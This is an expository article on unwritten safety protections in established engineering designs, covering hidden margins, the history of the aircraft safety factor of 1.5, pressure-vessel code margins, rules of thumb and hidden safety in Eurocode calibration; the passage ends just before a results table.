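# Unwritten safety knowledge in established engineering designs

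## What unwritten protections in engineering design are

An unwritten protection is a feature of an engineering design, or of the design's setting, that reduces harm but that no stated requirement covers. Engineers and historians of technology have long maintained that established designs, meaning types that people have built many times while keeping or changing features based on experience, are full of such protections. Typical candidates are spare thickness, rounded corners and customary hole spacings. If the claim is right, a specification omits some of what makes a product safe, and anyone who works from the specification alone can remove a protection without noticing. This could happen when an engineer cuts costs, a computer program minimizes weight, or an AI model trained on old designs produces new ones.

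The American historian of technology Eugene Ferguson gives an example from household refrigerators in *How Engineers Lose Touch*, published in Invention & Technology. Refrigerators had used reciprocating compressors since the 1920s. In 1986 General Electric switched to rotary compressors, which were common in air conditioners and which its managers expected to be much cheaper to build. In an air conditioner, a stream of air happens to cool the compressor and the lubricating oil sealed inside it, but even an exact drawing of the compressor would not show this. A refrigerator has no such stream, and GE's designers did not provide one. After almost a year the compressors began to give trouble, and the company replaced more than a million of them at a cost of about $450 million. Besides lacking this airflow, the design demanded finer tolerances than any mass-produced machine had, and the company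 had cut its life tests short.

### Factor of safety, margin and detailing rule

A factor of safety is the ratio of the load a part must be able to carry to the greatest load its designers expect it to carry. If designers expect a bracket to carry at most 10 kilonewtons and the rules set a factor of 1.5, the usual figure for aircraft structures, the bracket must be able to carry 15 kilonewtons.

Margin is capacity beyond the stated requirements. If the bracket must withstand 15 kilonewtons, including the safety factor, and breaks only at 19, it has a margin of 4. Anyone can look up the safety factor, and a changed design still has to satisfy it, but no rule requires anyone to keep the extra 4 kilonewtons. An engineer could thin the bracket until its strength is 15 kilonewtons and still meet every written requirement. The margin may come from the plate thicknesses a supplier happens to stock,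 from a cautious calculation, or from a designer's memory of a bracket that broke.

Detailing rules are habitual rules about small features such as hole spacing, fillets, ties and connections. A fillet is a rounded inside corner, which spreads stress that a sharp corner would concentrate. Ferguson (1977), in *The Mind's Eye*, imagined a diesel engine designer considering whether a part can have square corners, to gain volume, or needs a fillet for strength. Such a rule may appear in all the textbooks without any of them covering a problem it prevents.

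### Three meanings of "unwritten"

Sometimes a person knows a protection and its purpose but has never written it down. Kitplanes' *The Master’s Kiss* describes a habit of this type, which its writer learned from a master builder of metal aircraft. Before setting a rivet into a dimpled hole, the builder turns a cutting bit one and a half times in the dimple, shaving off a very fine layer so that the rivet head fits perfectly. The trick concerns fit more than safety, but it shows that recording a habit can take little work, since a paragraph in a magazine was enough.

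A harder case is skill that its holder cannot fully put into words. The standard account comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that we know things we cannot tell. A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how, and may have an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi argues that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and only relies on its parts, so a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Recognition works the same way, and a physician learns to identify a disease at the bedside, not from a list of symptoms. A technician with thirty years' experience in GE's test laboratory had this kind of skill. He reported that the compressors had not failed in the shortened tests but did not look right, and his superiors discounted his opinion.

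In the third meaning, nobody holds the knowledge. A feature may be present only because designs without it failed and people stopped building them. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, explained the mechanism in a 1997 interview with *Invention & Technology*, "What Engineers Know", using the psychologist Donald Campbell's phrase "blind variation and selective retention". Engineers choose sensibly what to try, but the variation is blind because they cannot foresee how something brand new will turn out. As Ferguson remarked, early motorcycle designers could not use science to decide where to put the engine, battery and fuel tank, and the wrong choices became clear only over time. Makers then copied the surviving designs whole. *What is Technology?* (Nightingale, 2014) makes the general point that a person can know how to produce an effect without knowing how the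 effect comes about.

Admirers of old designs tend to overestimate how well this kind of selection guarantees safety. It preserves everything in the surviving version, including useless features, and does not protect against hazards that the type has not yet met. A feature's age is therefore poor evidence that it protects anyone. Undiscovered protections are also hard to prove, because every example in the literature is one that somebody has since discovered, usually after losing it.

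A protection can also be missing from the requirements even though the reason for it has been published. In the 1920s O. H. Ammann designed the George Washington Bridge without the stiffening trusses that John Roebling and other builders of suspension bridges had thought necessary against wind. Other engineers extended the idea to long bridges that were narrower and lighter than Ammann's, and one of these, at Tacoma Narrows, collapsed in 1940. The engineering historian David Billington later argued that Ammann's decision led directly to the collapse, which Ammann's defenders took as an attack on his reputation. Published records already described very similar failures from the nineteenth century, as Billington also pointed out, but no requirement directed the designers to them.

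### What the historians of engineering argue

Vincenti's book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) is the best-known account of engineering knowledge. It deals mainly with normal design, in which engineers already understand how a device works and agree on its usual arrangement. Pitt's *What Engineers Know* (2001) reproduces Vincenti's five levels of such work, from highest to lowest: project definition, overall layout, major components, the disciplines within each component, and highly specific problems such as the cross-section of a wing. Vincenti took most of his cases from the lower levels, which historians had neglected, and most detailing rules belong there too.

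The flush rivet is one of those cases. As aluminum aircraft grew faster in the 1930s, protruding rivet heads became a serious source of drag, and manufacturers wanted heads that lay level with the skin. The idea is simple, but according to *Invention of Flush Riveting*, a summary of Vincenti's chapter posted on a forum for amateur aircraft builders, companies had to develop new tools and strength tests, and they used head angles from 78 to 130 degrees before 100 became standard. Builders can make the recess by pressing the sheet into a dimple between two dies or by cutting a conical countersink. The rule still used today, according to Kitplanes' *Dimpling for Beauty and Speed*, is to dimple aluminum sheet up to about 0.032 inch thick and countersink anything thicker, because thick metal will not deform properly.

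Even at the time, writers on flush riveting recorded it in pieces. Berlin (1939), in *Flush Riveting Considerations for Quantity Production*, set out to identify the tools that factories would need and expressly left aerodynamics and strength aside. Meanwhile, mechanics were learning by feel how much pressure to apply, which Vincenti treated as knowledge in its own right. A drawing of the finished joint records the head angle but very little of this other knowledge.

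Vincenti sorted what engineers know into six kinds, which Schmidt summarizes in *What Structural Engineers Know* (2008): fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and "design instrumentalities" (the procedures, ways of thinking and judgment used to carry out a design). Factors of safety fall under quantitative data, along with the properties of materials. Unwritten protections are more likely to be among the practical considerations, which engineers learn mostly on the job and, as Schmidt notes, often hold unconsciously. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025), a reassessment of Vincenti, places rules of thumb in the same group and describes their form: in situation A, it is a good idea to do B. Such a rule gives a condition and an instruction but not the reason, so an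 engineer can follow it for a whole career and be unable to say when it stops applying.

Much of an engineer's working knowledge may be home-grown in this way. Schmidt reports a study by Diane Bailey and Julie Gainsburg of Stanford University, who observed three small structural engineering firms in the San Francisco Bay area. More than 70 percent of the knowledge they saw in use came out of practice, and the rest was historically established. The figure is only suggestive, because three firms are a small sample and knowledge that comes out of practice may still be recorded in a firm's files.

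Much engineering knowledge, however, is written down. Pitt stresses that engineers catalogue their solutions in reference works, which anyone can apply anywhere. Critics sneer at this as "cookbook engineering", but he considers it a strength because the solutions are more dependable than scientific theories that later theories overturn. Stacey and colleagues find that Vincenti underrated methods, the explicit procedures that engineers teach and hand on, so a larger share of know-how is written down than his account implies. Both points are fair. But Pitt adds that the user must factor in the appropriate contingencies, and GE's designers went wrong at that step with the refrigerator. Rotary compressors were well documented, but the designers missed a circumstance of their use.

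Ferguson drew a more combative conclusion from cases like that one. He wrote in *Invention & Technology* that nearly all engineering failures come from faulty judgment rather than faulty calculation, and that no amount of engineering science or mathematics can replace judgment. He blamed engineering schools for dropping drawing, shop practice and plant visits in favor of analysis. His evidence was a folder of newspaper reports of failures, and he had no count of the successes that analysis made possible. One of his own cases also gives reason not to idealize earlier practice, because experience had taught the designers a rule but not its limits. The Quebec Bridge fell in 1907, long before computers, and killed seventy-four workmen after engineers had applied the rules for ordinary steel columns to enormous ones. Within a week, the reporter for *Engineering News* saw that practice had confirmed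 those rules only for ordinary sizes.

Henry Petroski, a professor of civil engineering and the author of *To Engineer Is Human: The Role of Failure in Successful Design*, considers failure the main source of design knowledge. More than a century ago, the editors of *Engineering News* held that the whole science of engineering had grown out of records of failures. They wished for a journal devoted entirely to failures, but it never appeared. One of Petroski's examples is the roof of the Hartford Civic Center, which collapsed under snow in 1978, a few hours after several thousand people had watched a basketball game beneath it. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel rods. Engineers had seldom built space frames before computers arrived because the hand calculations were so laborious. Petroski complained that a computer's six significant figures inspire unwarranted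 confidence. His example also illustrates the selection argument, because engineers had built so few space frames that few had failed, and the design had had little chance to accumulate protections that nobody had thought of.

### Tacit, or merely unrecorded?

Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge like the technician's cannot be put into words or just hasn't been yet. *Tacit Knowledge*, an LSE background paper, distinguishes two readings of Polanyi. On the weak reading, a skilled person's rules can work without being stated, while on the strong reading, nobody could state them. The paper argues that Polanyi switches between the two, using the strong reading to impress and falling back on the weak one because it is easier to defend.

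The sharpest objection in LSE's account comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor argued that nobody can know how to do something unless the question "How does one do it?" has an answer, whether or not the doer can give it. He then imagined a machine that reproduces the skilled behavior perfectly. A person can translate the instructions in its program into English, so he concluded that the skill must be expressible too. The last step is weak because two mechanisms can produce the same result in different ways, as quartz and mechanical watches do. Still, such a machine would show that the task itself does not depend on tacit knowledge.

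Polanyi wrote that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though never enough to teach it without practice. The history of aviation suggests that much of this kind of knowledge can be put into words. Nightingale recounts that aeronautical engineers who wanted to know how much instability pilots liked in an aircraft sat on the pilots' laps to feel it, because asking them worked less well. Vincenti's chapter on the same problem describes how researchers eventually wrote specifications for flying qualities, using instruments, test flights on many aircraft and comparison with pilots' opinions. The GE technician's unease also had grounds that could be described: discoloration from heat, worn-looking bearing surfaces and a black oily crust on some parts.

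For engineering, then, the weak reading fits the evidence better, though turning a feel into a specification can take years of research. Until someone does that research, the skill passes from person to person, as Polanyi described, and disappears if it goes unpracticed for a generation. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi’s Terminology* quotes his line that apprentices absorb even rules "not explicitly known to the master himself". The dispute doesn't affect protections that exist through selection alone. A fillet resists cracking even if nobody has ever known why it is there, and an engineer can measure it.

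### Where a protection can sit

Some protections, such as fillets and stiffening trusses, are part of a design's geometry. A careful copy reproduces them unless the copyist mistakes an odd dimension for an accident and "corrects" it.

Other protections lie in the material and the manufacturing process. According to EAA, the American association for people who build their own aircraft, builders use countersunk rivets chiefly to reduce drag, but dimpling the hole also strengthens the joint by adding the sheet's cross-section to the strength of the union. A builder who instead cut countersinks into the same thin sheet would remove metal and lose that extra strength, though the skin would be just as smooth and the joints would look the same from outside.

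The third place is the surrounding system, which includes the air conditioner's stream of air. Surroundings can also become harmful. Ferguson mentions the Metroliner rail cars, which could not run in a snowstorm because a fan that worked fine in dry weather sucked snow into the electrical system.

Finally, a protection may lie in the habits of builders and users. EAA warns that setting a rivet well with a hammer and a bucking bar, a block held against the rivet's tail, takes a surprising amount of practice, so the strength of a riveted joint depends partly on who made it. Users can also undo a deliberate protection. At Exxon's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, an automatic shut-off valve was wedged open for twelve years because its alarm kept interrupting the flow. By Exxon's account, the pipe never leaked in that time until January 1, 1990, when it split and spilled more than 500,000 gallons.

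### The weak claim and the strong claim

Discussions of the wisdom of old designs tend to conflate two claims. The weaker claim is that some protections are unwritten. Examples are enough to establish it, and the dimpled joint and the stream of cooling air largely do so. The other claim concerns how much of a product's safety comes from features that no requirement mentions, which these examples don't show.

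The strong claim, that copying the form of an established design keeps its unwritten protections, is much less secure, though people act on it whenever they rely on precedent. It is plausible for geometry if the copy is exact and meets the same loads. It is doubtful for manufacturing processes, which a drawing may not specify, and even more doubtful for surroundings and habits, which are not part of the form. The refrigerator does not settle the question, because GE designed its own compressor instead of copying a proven one. Better tests come from faithful copies used in new settings, and from changed designs that still met every written requirement, as lighter floor joists did.

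## Finding the protections and the reasons for them

Before changing an established design, an engineer needs to know which of its features the specification does not explain, and why they are there. Measurement provides only part of this information. Bending a wing until it breaks shows how much spare strength it has, but not why someone added it.

### Taking stock of a design

The first step is to compare the drawings, parts list and operating instructions with the written requirements, and identify which requirement each dimension, material and process step satisfies. Any that satisfy no written requirement go on a list, along with anything much larger or stronger than its requirement demands.

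Some numbers in the requirements also belong on the list, because a rule can protect against a hazard it doesn't mention. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found an example when it compared two editions of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler and pressure vessel code. The code's basic rules for pressure vessels (Section VIII, Division 1) limit the allowable stress to two-thirds of the stress at which the metal yields. This limit prevents plastic collapse, in which the metal stretches permanently until the vessel gives way. The rules don't give this reason for the limit, and they contain no explicit rule against plastic collapse.

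Omissions can have reasons too. The same code sets no toughness requirements for power boilers because brittle fracture is very unlikely at the high temperatures where they run. It also sets no fatigue requirements for them because boilers generally don't go through repeated load cycles. An owner who starts and stops a boiler every day breaks no rule, but the assumption about load cycles no longer holds.

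The next step is to search for the reasons behind the protections. Code commentaries and the background reports of standards committees may explain why a committee chose a particular number. Accident reports can connect a feature with a particular failure. Old drawings show when a feature first appeared, which narrows the search to problems that occurred shortly before then. Retired staff may remember reasons that nobody recorded.

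Asking senior engineers can uncover the origin of even an obscure rule. Space Shuttle engineers calculated the stress in a part from its average drawing thickness or from a figure slightly above the minimum, whichever was less. Senior engineers on the project traced this rule to an internal standard at Douglas Aircraft, as Zipay, Modlin and Larsen report in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. The International Space Station's stricter rule required engineers to use the minimum thickness when calculating stress in pressure vessels and other critical parts. The recorded reason was that the station would stay in orbit for more than fifteen years, without inspection or repair, under loads that nobody could fully foresee.

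The record for each feature should state the hazard, the failure that prompted the feature, and whether the hazard still exists. It should also give the evidence for each answer, so that a later reader can tell a documented reason from a recollection or a guess. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry, and much safer than a plausible invention. Reviewers can then check a design change against the record.

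Some features will turn out not to protect against any hazard. *On the Social Psychology of the Safety Factor*, a case study of one practicing mechanical engineer, concluded that personality and social influences sometimes outweighed technical ones in his designs. A generous margin may reflect only the designer's temperament, though a study of one engineer cannot show how common this is.

### Where the aircraft factor of 1.5 came from

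US law requires a safety factor of 1.5 on an aircraft's greatest expected load, called the limit load, yet the history of that factor was almost lost. Muller and Schmid (1978) reconstructed it for the US Air Force in *Factor of Safety*, relying almost entirely on a few earlier histories, the only specific sources they knew of. Two people who took part in the events had written the most important of these: Epstein, who prepared the Air Corps structures specification of 1936, and Shanley, who had worked for the Civil Aeronautics Administration.

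In the 1920s engineers designed airplanes to load factors, which are multiples of the airplane's weight that the structure must survive. They generally assumed a factor of safety of about 2.0 over the greatest load a pilot would probably impose, but they had little flight data to support this. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a fighter designed for a load factor of 8.5, and the instruments recorded 7.8, so the factor of safety on that flight was only about 1.1.

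The Air Corps introduced a factor of 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tail loads. Test flights of a PW-9 fighter at about that time measured tail loads of roughly two-thirds of the design values. One report assumed a factor of safety of 2.0, found the measured loads too high, and recommended raising the design loads. Another assumed a factor of 1.5 and found the same loads just right. The measurements gave no basis for choosing between the two factors, because each report had assumed one at the start.

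The choice of 1.5 as the factor of safety was based on experience in service. Epstein recalled that airplanes were flying at two-thirds or more of their ultimate load factors without harm to their structures. Shanley preferred 1.5 to 2.0 because it gave pilots a higher permitted load, and he pointed out that it imposed no penalty on existing airplanes. In March 1934 the Air Corps made 1.5 a formal requirement for airplane structures in general. According to *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014), nobody could justify the figure statistically at the time. Zipay and colleagues write that the figure, like the rules of baseball, has no single origin.

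No particular crash led to the factor of 1.5, so a record of it would have nothing under "failure that prompted it". Engineers inferred the factor from airplanes that had not broken. That is weaker evidence than a failure, because it shows that the strength was enough for the flying done so far but not how much of it was necessary.

A false account of the factor's origin later put it at risk. The aluminum alloy that came into use in the 1930s, 24ST, broke at about 1.5 times the stress at which it yielded, and some writers supposed that the factor came from this ratio. Epstein denied it. The tail-load factor came before the alloy, and the aluminum in use at the time, 17ST, would have given a ratio of about 1.7. But in 1939 the chief of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps engineering center, believed the story, and he seriously considered reducing the factor because newer alloys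 yielded closer to their breaking point. He took no action after hearing another explanation, that the factor reflected uncertainties such as fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of the metal, and might also help an airplane survive shell fire.

### What the factor covers

Zipay and colleagues, structural engineers at NASA, give a shorter list. In their account, the factor covers accidental loads above the limit, deflections above limit load that could endanger the structure, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed. They exclude errors of analysis, poor design, variations in material properties and manufacturing mistakes. The table compares their list with the 1939 explanation and with the purposes given in the second report on the PW-9's tail loads, from the early 1930s. A dash means the item is not in that list.

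| Source of trouble | Early 1930s | 1939 | Zipay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads above those expected | Yes | – | Yes |
| Excessive deflection | – | – | Yes |
| Metal thinner than nominal | – | Yes | Yes, within tolerance |
| Inexact stress analysis | Yes | Yes | No |
| Imperfect or variable material | Yes | – | No |
| Fatigue | – | Yes | – |
| Manufacturing mistakes | – | – | No |
| Shell fire | – | Possibly | – |

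The clearest conflict is over whether the safety factor allows for errors in stress analysis. Both of the older lists include the approximations of analysis among the reasons for the factor. The history therefore does not support Zipay and colleagues' argument that, because the factor is older than computer modeling, no part of it can be there to make up for modeling errors. Their argument makes more sense as advice, since an engineer who uses the factor to cover careless modeling has less margin left for a violent gust.

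The thickness allowance can use up part of the safety factor before the aircraft flies. Under the Shuttle rule, the stress calculation for a part whose strength was critical could use up to 1.10 times the minimum drawing thickness. A part made at exactly the minimum thickness still passes inspection, but its strength in simple tension is proportional to its thickness. If it was designed to a factor of 1.5 using the full allowance, its actual factor is 1.5 divided by 1.10, or about 1.36.

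Protection against manufacturing mistakes is a purer example of an unwritten protection. Some engineers believe that the factor allows for misdrilled holes, wrong fasteners or even missing components. Zipay and colleagues reject this and call any such rescue "merely a serendipitous occurrence". They are right that nobody should plan on it, but the extra strength is real and may have saved structures whose defects nobody found. An engineer who lowered the factor after checking only its official purposes would also give up some of this accidental protection. Zipay and colleagues acknowledge that a lower factor shortens an airframe's fatigue life too, by raising its everyday stresses, although fatigue is not on their list.

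Over long careers, three people found that many engineers responsible for major structural components did not know where the factor came from or misunderstood its role. Many aerospace courses leave it out, and engineers learn to use it on the job. This is an impression, not a survey result, but Muller and Schmid had made the same remark about frequent users of the factor in 1978.

The main hazard, a load above the limit, remains. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust considerably stronger than its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to five times gravity, before the captain recovered control. On the first Space Shuttle flight, the pressure pulse from the booster ignition had a higher frequency than engineers had expected. Because that frequency matched the orbiter's natural bending frequency, the pulse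 buckled a strut.

### Numbers that lost their conditions

Engineers commonly design spacecraft with a safety factor of 1.4, and its history shows why a record should include the conditions attached to a number. The figure came from an Air Force study for the booster of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned spaceplane. The booster's engineers wanted to save weight by running the metal closer to its yield point, and they paired the 1.4 with a separate factor of 1.1 against yielding. They meant the pair only for that booster. NASA programs later adopted the 1.4 but accepted a yield factor of 1.0, which removed the extra protection against yielding.

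NASA made up for the lower factor on those spacecraft with other safeguards, including software updates on launch day to control the loads during ascent and restrictions on how a vehicle could fly during reentry. These safeguards are part of how a vehicle is operated, so a team that borrows only the 1.4 from a structural standard does not get them. The weight reduction is also modest. Zipay and colleagues estimate, from a study of aluminum airplanes built between 1930 and 1950, that using a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 reduces structural weight by about 4 percent.

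A safety factor of 2.0 for untested structures spread in a similar way. Early in the Shuttle program, engineers agreed to use it for modifications to Air Force payloads that had already passed strength tests. The space station's rules allowed it for certain structures designed mainly for loads in orbit. Payload designers passed the number along until it became the customary justification for not testing a structure. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a high factor cannot make up for brittle material or a misunderstood load path.

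### A margin that engineers reduced on purpose

Finding the reason for a margin can also show that the design no longer needs all of it. The ASME code calculates the allowable stress in a pressure vessel partly by dividing the metal's tensile strength, the stress at which it breaks, by a fixed factor. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) dates the factor of 4.0 to the 1950s and gives the technical case for reducing it to 3.5. That change entered Division 1 on July 1, 1999. An earlier reduction from 5 to 4 is often reported, but this report has not confirmed it. The Hendrix Group's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) mentions revisions since the first code of 1914 but doesn't give their figures.

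The case for 3.5 rested on changes in the hazards. According to the Hendrix Group's summary, steelmaking, welding and inspection had improved over half a century, and engineers had learned much more about fracture toughness, a metal's resistance to crack growth. The Welding Research Council also examined burst tests, failure records and other countries' codes. The failure records matter most for unwritten protections, because vessels in service have been exposed to hazards that nobody thought of and that a list of reasons would therefore omit.

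The effect on a vessel depends on its steel. A steel that breaks at 480 megapascals and yields at 260 had an allowable stress of 480 divided by 4, or 120 megapascals, under the old factor, and has one of about 137 under the new factor. Both are below the separate limit of two-thirds of yield, which is 173 megapascals. Since the wall thickness needed to resist internal pressure is roughly inversely proportional to the allowable stress, the wall can be about an eighth thinner. A steel with the same breaking strength that yielded at 195 megapascals would reach its yield limit at 130 and gain only about half as much. ASME did not change the yield limit or the allowable stresses at temperatures high enough for the metal to creep, or stretch slowly under a steady load.

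Inspection and safety margin can substitute for each other. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, ASME requires a safety factor of 5 for heating boilers but only 3 for nuclear components because the nuclear rules demand extensive quality checks. A designer who copied the factor of 3 without the checks would omit the protection that justifies it. The Welding Research Council likewise considered factors as low as 1.8 for the ASME code's alternative rules, together with changes to the requirements for design and construction.

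### Two rules of thumb

Aerospace engineers customarily place a fastener at least twice its diameter from the edge of a metal part, so a 6-millimeter bolt goes at least 12 millimeters from the edge. If the hole is too close, the bolt can tear out through the edge, as a page tears out of a ring binder. The newsletter writer surjan explains that engineers who follow the rule can skip further calculation for most fasteners. The writer adds that the distance was "apparently" raised from one and a half diameters after the 1950s crashes of the de Havilland Comet, a British jet airliner.

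That link to the Comet is unconfirmed and somewhat doubtful, because investigators blamed the crashes on fatigue cracking of the pressurized cabin, which is a different failure from a bolt tearing through an edge. A wider edge might help against both, but showing that the crashes changed the rule would require a design manual or company standard from the period. Until someone finds one, the record should give tear-out as the hazard and leave the origin open. The rule does not depend on the story, since an engineer can test for tear-out today.

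Medieval masons made the wall supporting an arch a little more than a fifth as thick as the arch was wide, a rule that worked although they did not know why. *Reclaiming Engineering in the Minds of the Public* (Hammack, 2021) describes how a head mason, who probably could not read or calculate a ratio, found the thickness with a rope. He draped the rope along the template of the arch, cut it to length, folded it in thirds and marked the two folds on the arch. He then stretched a rope from one mark down to the point where the arch met the nearer wall, and continued the line outward and downward for the same distance. The horizontal distance from that point on the wall to the end of the line was the thickness of the support.

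The geometry of this method makes the wall thickness depend on the arch's shape as well as its span. The thickness is a quarter of the span for a semicircular arch and about 23 percent of the span for a pointed arch whose two sides are arcs with a radius equal to the span. Rounder arches push outward harder than tall pointed ones, so a mason using the rope builds the thicker wall where it is needed without having to know anything about thrust.

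Hammack says the rule worked because the buildings loaded the stone to far below its strength, though the masons never knew this. A stone column would have to be 6,500 feet tall to crush its own base, and the spire of Salisbury Cathedral, the tallest of the Middle Ages by Hammack's account, reaches 404 feet. Because the stone had so much spare strength, stability depended on proportions, and the same proportions could serve a small church and a large one. The rule would fail disastrously in a skyscraper. Masons passed on such rules by word of mouth, and the rules disappeared when iron and steel arrived. Historians have pieced them together only in the last fifty years, from fifteenth-century pamphlets and measurements of the buildings.

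### How selection builds in what nobody understands

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on how people can reach a good design without understanding it. French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Two things determined the time. Weights close to the axle let the wheel spin up faster, and an off-center arrangement could give it a better start. Each student had five tries and then passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next student in a chain of five. After the tries, each student was tested on picking the faster wheel in ten pairs.

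Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 meters per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve, with an average test score of 4.6 out of 10 at the start of the chains and 4.5 at the end.

In another 14 chains, students could also hand on a written theory of the wheel, but the wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels. A partly correct written explanation of a design feature can likewise draw attention away from whatever else the feature does, as the story about aluminum did at Wright Field.

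Researchers in Lyon have challenged the finding about understanding. They noticed that the test offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong and could have drawn many guesses. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that they rebuilt the apparatus, wrote new tests without that option and added a control group that never used the wheel. In their version, understanding improved along with speed.

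Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the wheel experiment a third time with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster. Their speed was unrelated to scores on the original type of test, but it was related to the quality of participants' written theories, which improved over the first four generations. The researchers concluded that the test was flawed because participants had practiced building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, a critic named Morin added that learners do not tinker at random. The students had avoided settings that were bad in both respects.

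Derex and his colleagues reply that they never denied a role for reasoning. They claimed only that improvement doesn't have to depend on how well people understand the technology. That narrower claim survives the criticism, although the original test is poor evidence that understanding did not improve. Real craftsmen seem to have a partial understanding of what they make. Skilled Hadza bow-makers, who depend on bows for their food, understand some of the mechanical trade-offs in a bow but not others, and some of their choices appear to follow custom.

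The wheel's builders learned their speed after every try, whereas the maker of a product may wait years for a safety failure. Suppose that leaving out a rib causes one product in a thousand to fail. A manufacturer would have to build almost 700 without the rib to have an even chance of seeing a failure, and would then have to trace it to the missing rib. Selection is therefore much more likely to produce protection against common failures than against rare ones. When a search turns up no reason for a feature, it helps to find out how many units people built without it and how long they used them.

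## Measuring the safety that codes and calculations leave unstated

Some of the spare strength in an established design comes from the way engineers calculate. If the standard method overstates the load on a beam or understates the beam's strength, everyone who follows it specifies a stronger beam than the stated safety factors require, and the drawing doesn't show the excess. Structural engineers call this excess hidden safety. They can estimate it by calculating probabilities of failure, or find it by loading a real structure until something breaks.

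### How a code checks a design

The Eurocodes, a family of European standards for buildings and bridges, apply separate safety factors to loads and to materials. An engineer starts from characteristic values, which are cautious estimates. The characteristic wind pressure is one that the wind has a 2 percent chance of exceeding in any year, and the characteristic strength of concrete is one that 95 percent of samples exceed. The engineer multiplies the load by one partial safety factor, γF, and divides the strength by another, γM. The design passes if the design load effect (the factored force in the part) is no greater than the design resistance:

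γF × characteristic load effect ≤ characteristic resistance ÷ γM

If a steel rod braces a wall against a characteristic wind force of 100 kilonewtons, the design load effect is 150 kilonewtons, because the Eurocode factor for wind is 1.5. The factor for the yield strength of steel is 1.0, so the rod needs a characteristic strength of at least 150 kilonewtons. Concrete in compression has a factor of 1.5, so a concrete strut under the same force would need at least 225 kilonewtons.

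To find how likely the rod is to fail, which this check does not show, an engineer describes the load and the strength as probability distributions and calculates the probability, Pf, that the load exceeds the strength. Suppose the greatest wind force in a year has a median of 66 kilonewtons and the rod's strength has a median of 177 kilonewtons, which fits the characteristic values above. Suppose both follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), with spreads of about 20 percent for the load and 10 percent for the strength. The rod then has about 5 chances in a million of failing in a given year.

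Engineers usually convert such small failure probabilities, Pf, into a reliability index, β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a normal curve, the probability of falling more than β standard deviations below the average is Pf. For the rod, β is ln(177/66) divided by √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 4.4. A higher index means a safer structure, and small differences matter, since an index of 3.8 corresponds to about 7 failures in 100,000.

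If the wind force on the wall is a fifth lower than the code assumes, the rod's index rises to 5.4 and its probability of failure falls to about 3 in 100 million. Neither safety factor changes, so an engineer who checked only the factors would not know that the rod was more than a hundred times safer than it needed to be.

### How past practice sets the target

Committees choose partial factors through code calibration. They assemble a portfolio of typical design situations, such as steel beams under snow and concrete columns under wind, and design each one with trial factors. They then calculate β for every design and adjust the factors until the β values are as close as possible to a target. In *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) minimize the sum of the squared differences between each β and the target, giving more weight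 to common types of structure.

Committees usually set the target reliability for a new code at the average for structures designed under the existing code, on the grounds that society has accepted it. This keeps the new code from changing the level of safety abruptly. But if part of that reliability comes from an overstated load, the new factors depend on the overstatement too, and nobody has worked out by how much. This does no harm while engineers keep using the old load model, but it becomes dangerous when someone substitutes a more accurate model and keeps the factors.

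In the early twentieth century, the UK's safety factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0, according to Teichgräber's *On the edge of structural code development* (2024). In 1939, when the war made steel scarce, the British Standards Institution reduced it to 1.8 for parts in direct tension and 1.6 for parts that bend. Engineers came to regard these lower values as reasonable, and after the war they settled on 1.7 for both. But the buildings' performance in use depended on all their safety, including any hidden in the calculations, so it could not show that 1.7 would be enough if loads were calculated more accurately.

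Some engineers deliberately keep old conservatism. The 2025 article *Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* bases its targets on the risks to life that current Eurocode practice implicitly accepts. It does so because the newer method, which weighs the cost of safety against a Life Quality Index, may permit higher risks than engineers accept today. This is a sensible precaution for a column whose failure could kill many people, but it preserves the overall level of safety without explaining it.

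### What better wind models did to safety

Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, worked out what happens when engineers replace the Eurocode's wind model and leave its safety factors alone. The code calculates wind pressure by multiplying four quantities:

- the velocity pressure, which depends on the wind speed at a height of 10 meters and comes from a national map of wind zones
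- the exposure coefficient, which allows for the roughness of the terrain and the height of the structure
- the force coefficient, which allows for the structure's shape
- the structural factor, which allows for gusts that do not strike the whole surface at once and for vibration

The advanced alternative uses wind measurements from the site and wind tunnel tests. For each method, the researchers estimated how much its results typically differ from the true characteristic values. They then designed a portfolio of structures in six materials, each under thirty mixtures of wind and permanent load, and calculated the failure probability of every design. They assumed the same winds and material strengths for both sets of designs.

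The table gives the results relative to the standard Eurocode designs. The design value is the strength the check requires, averaged over the portfolio.

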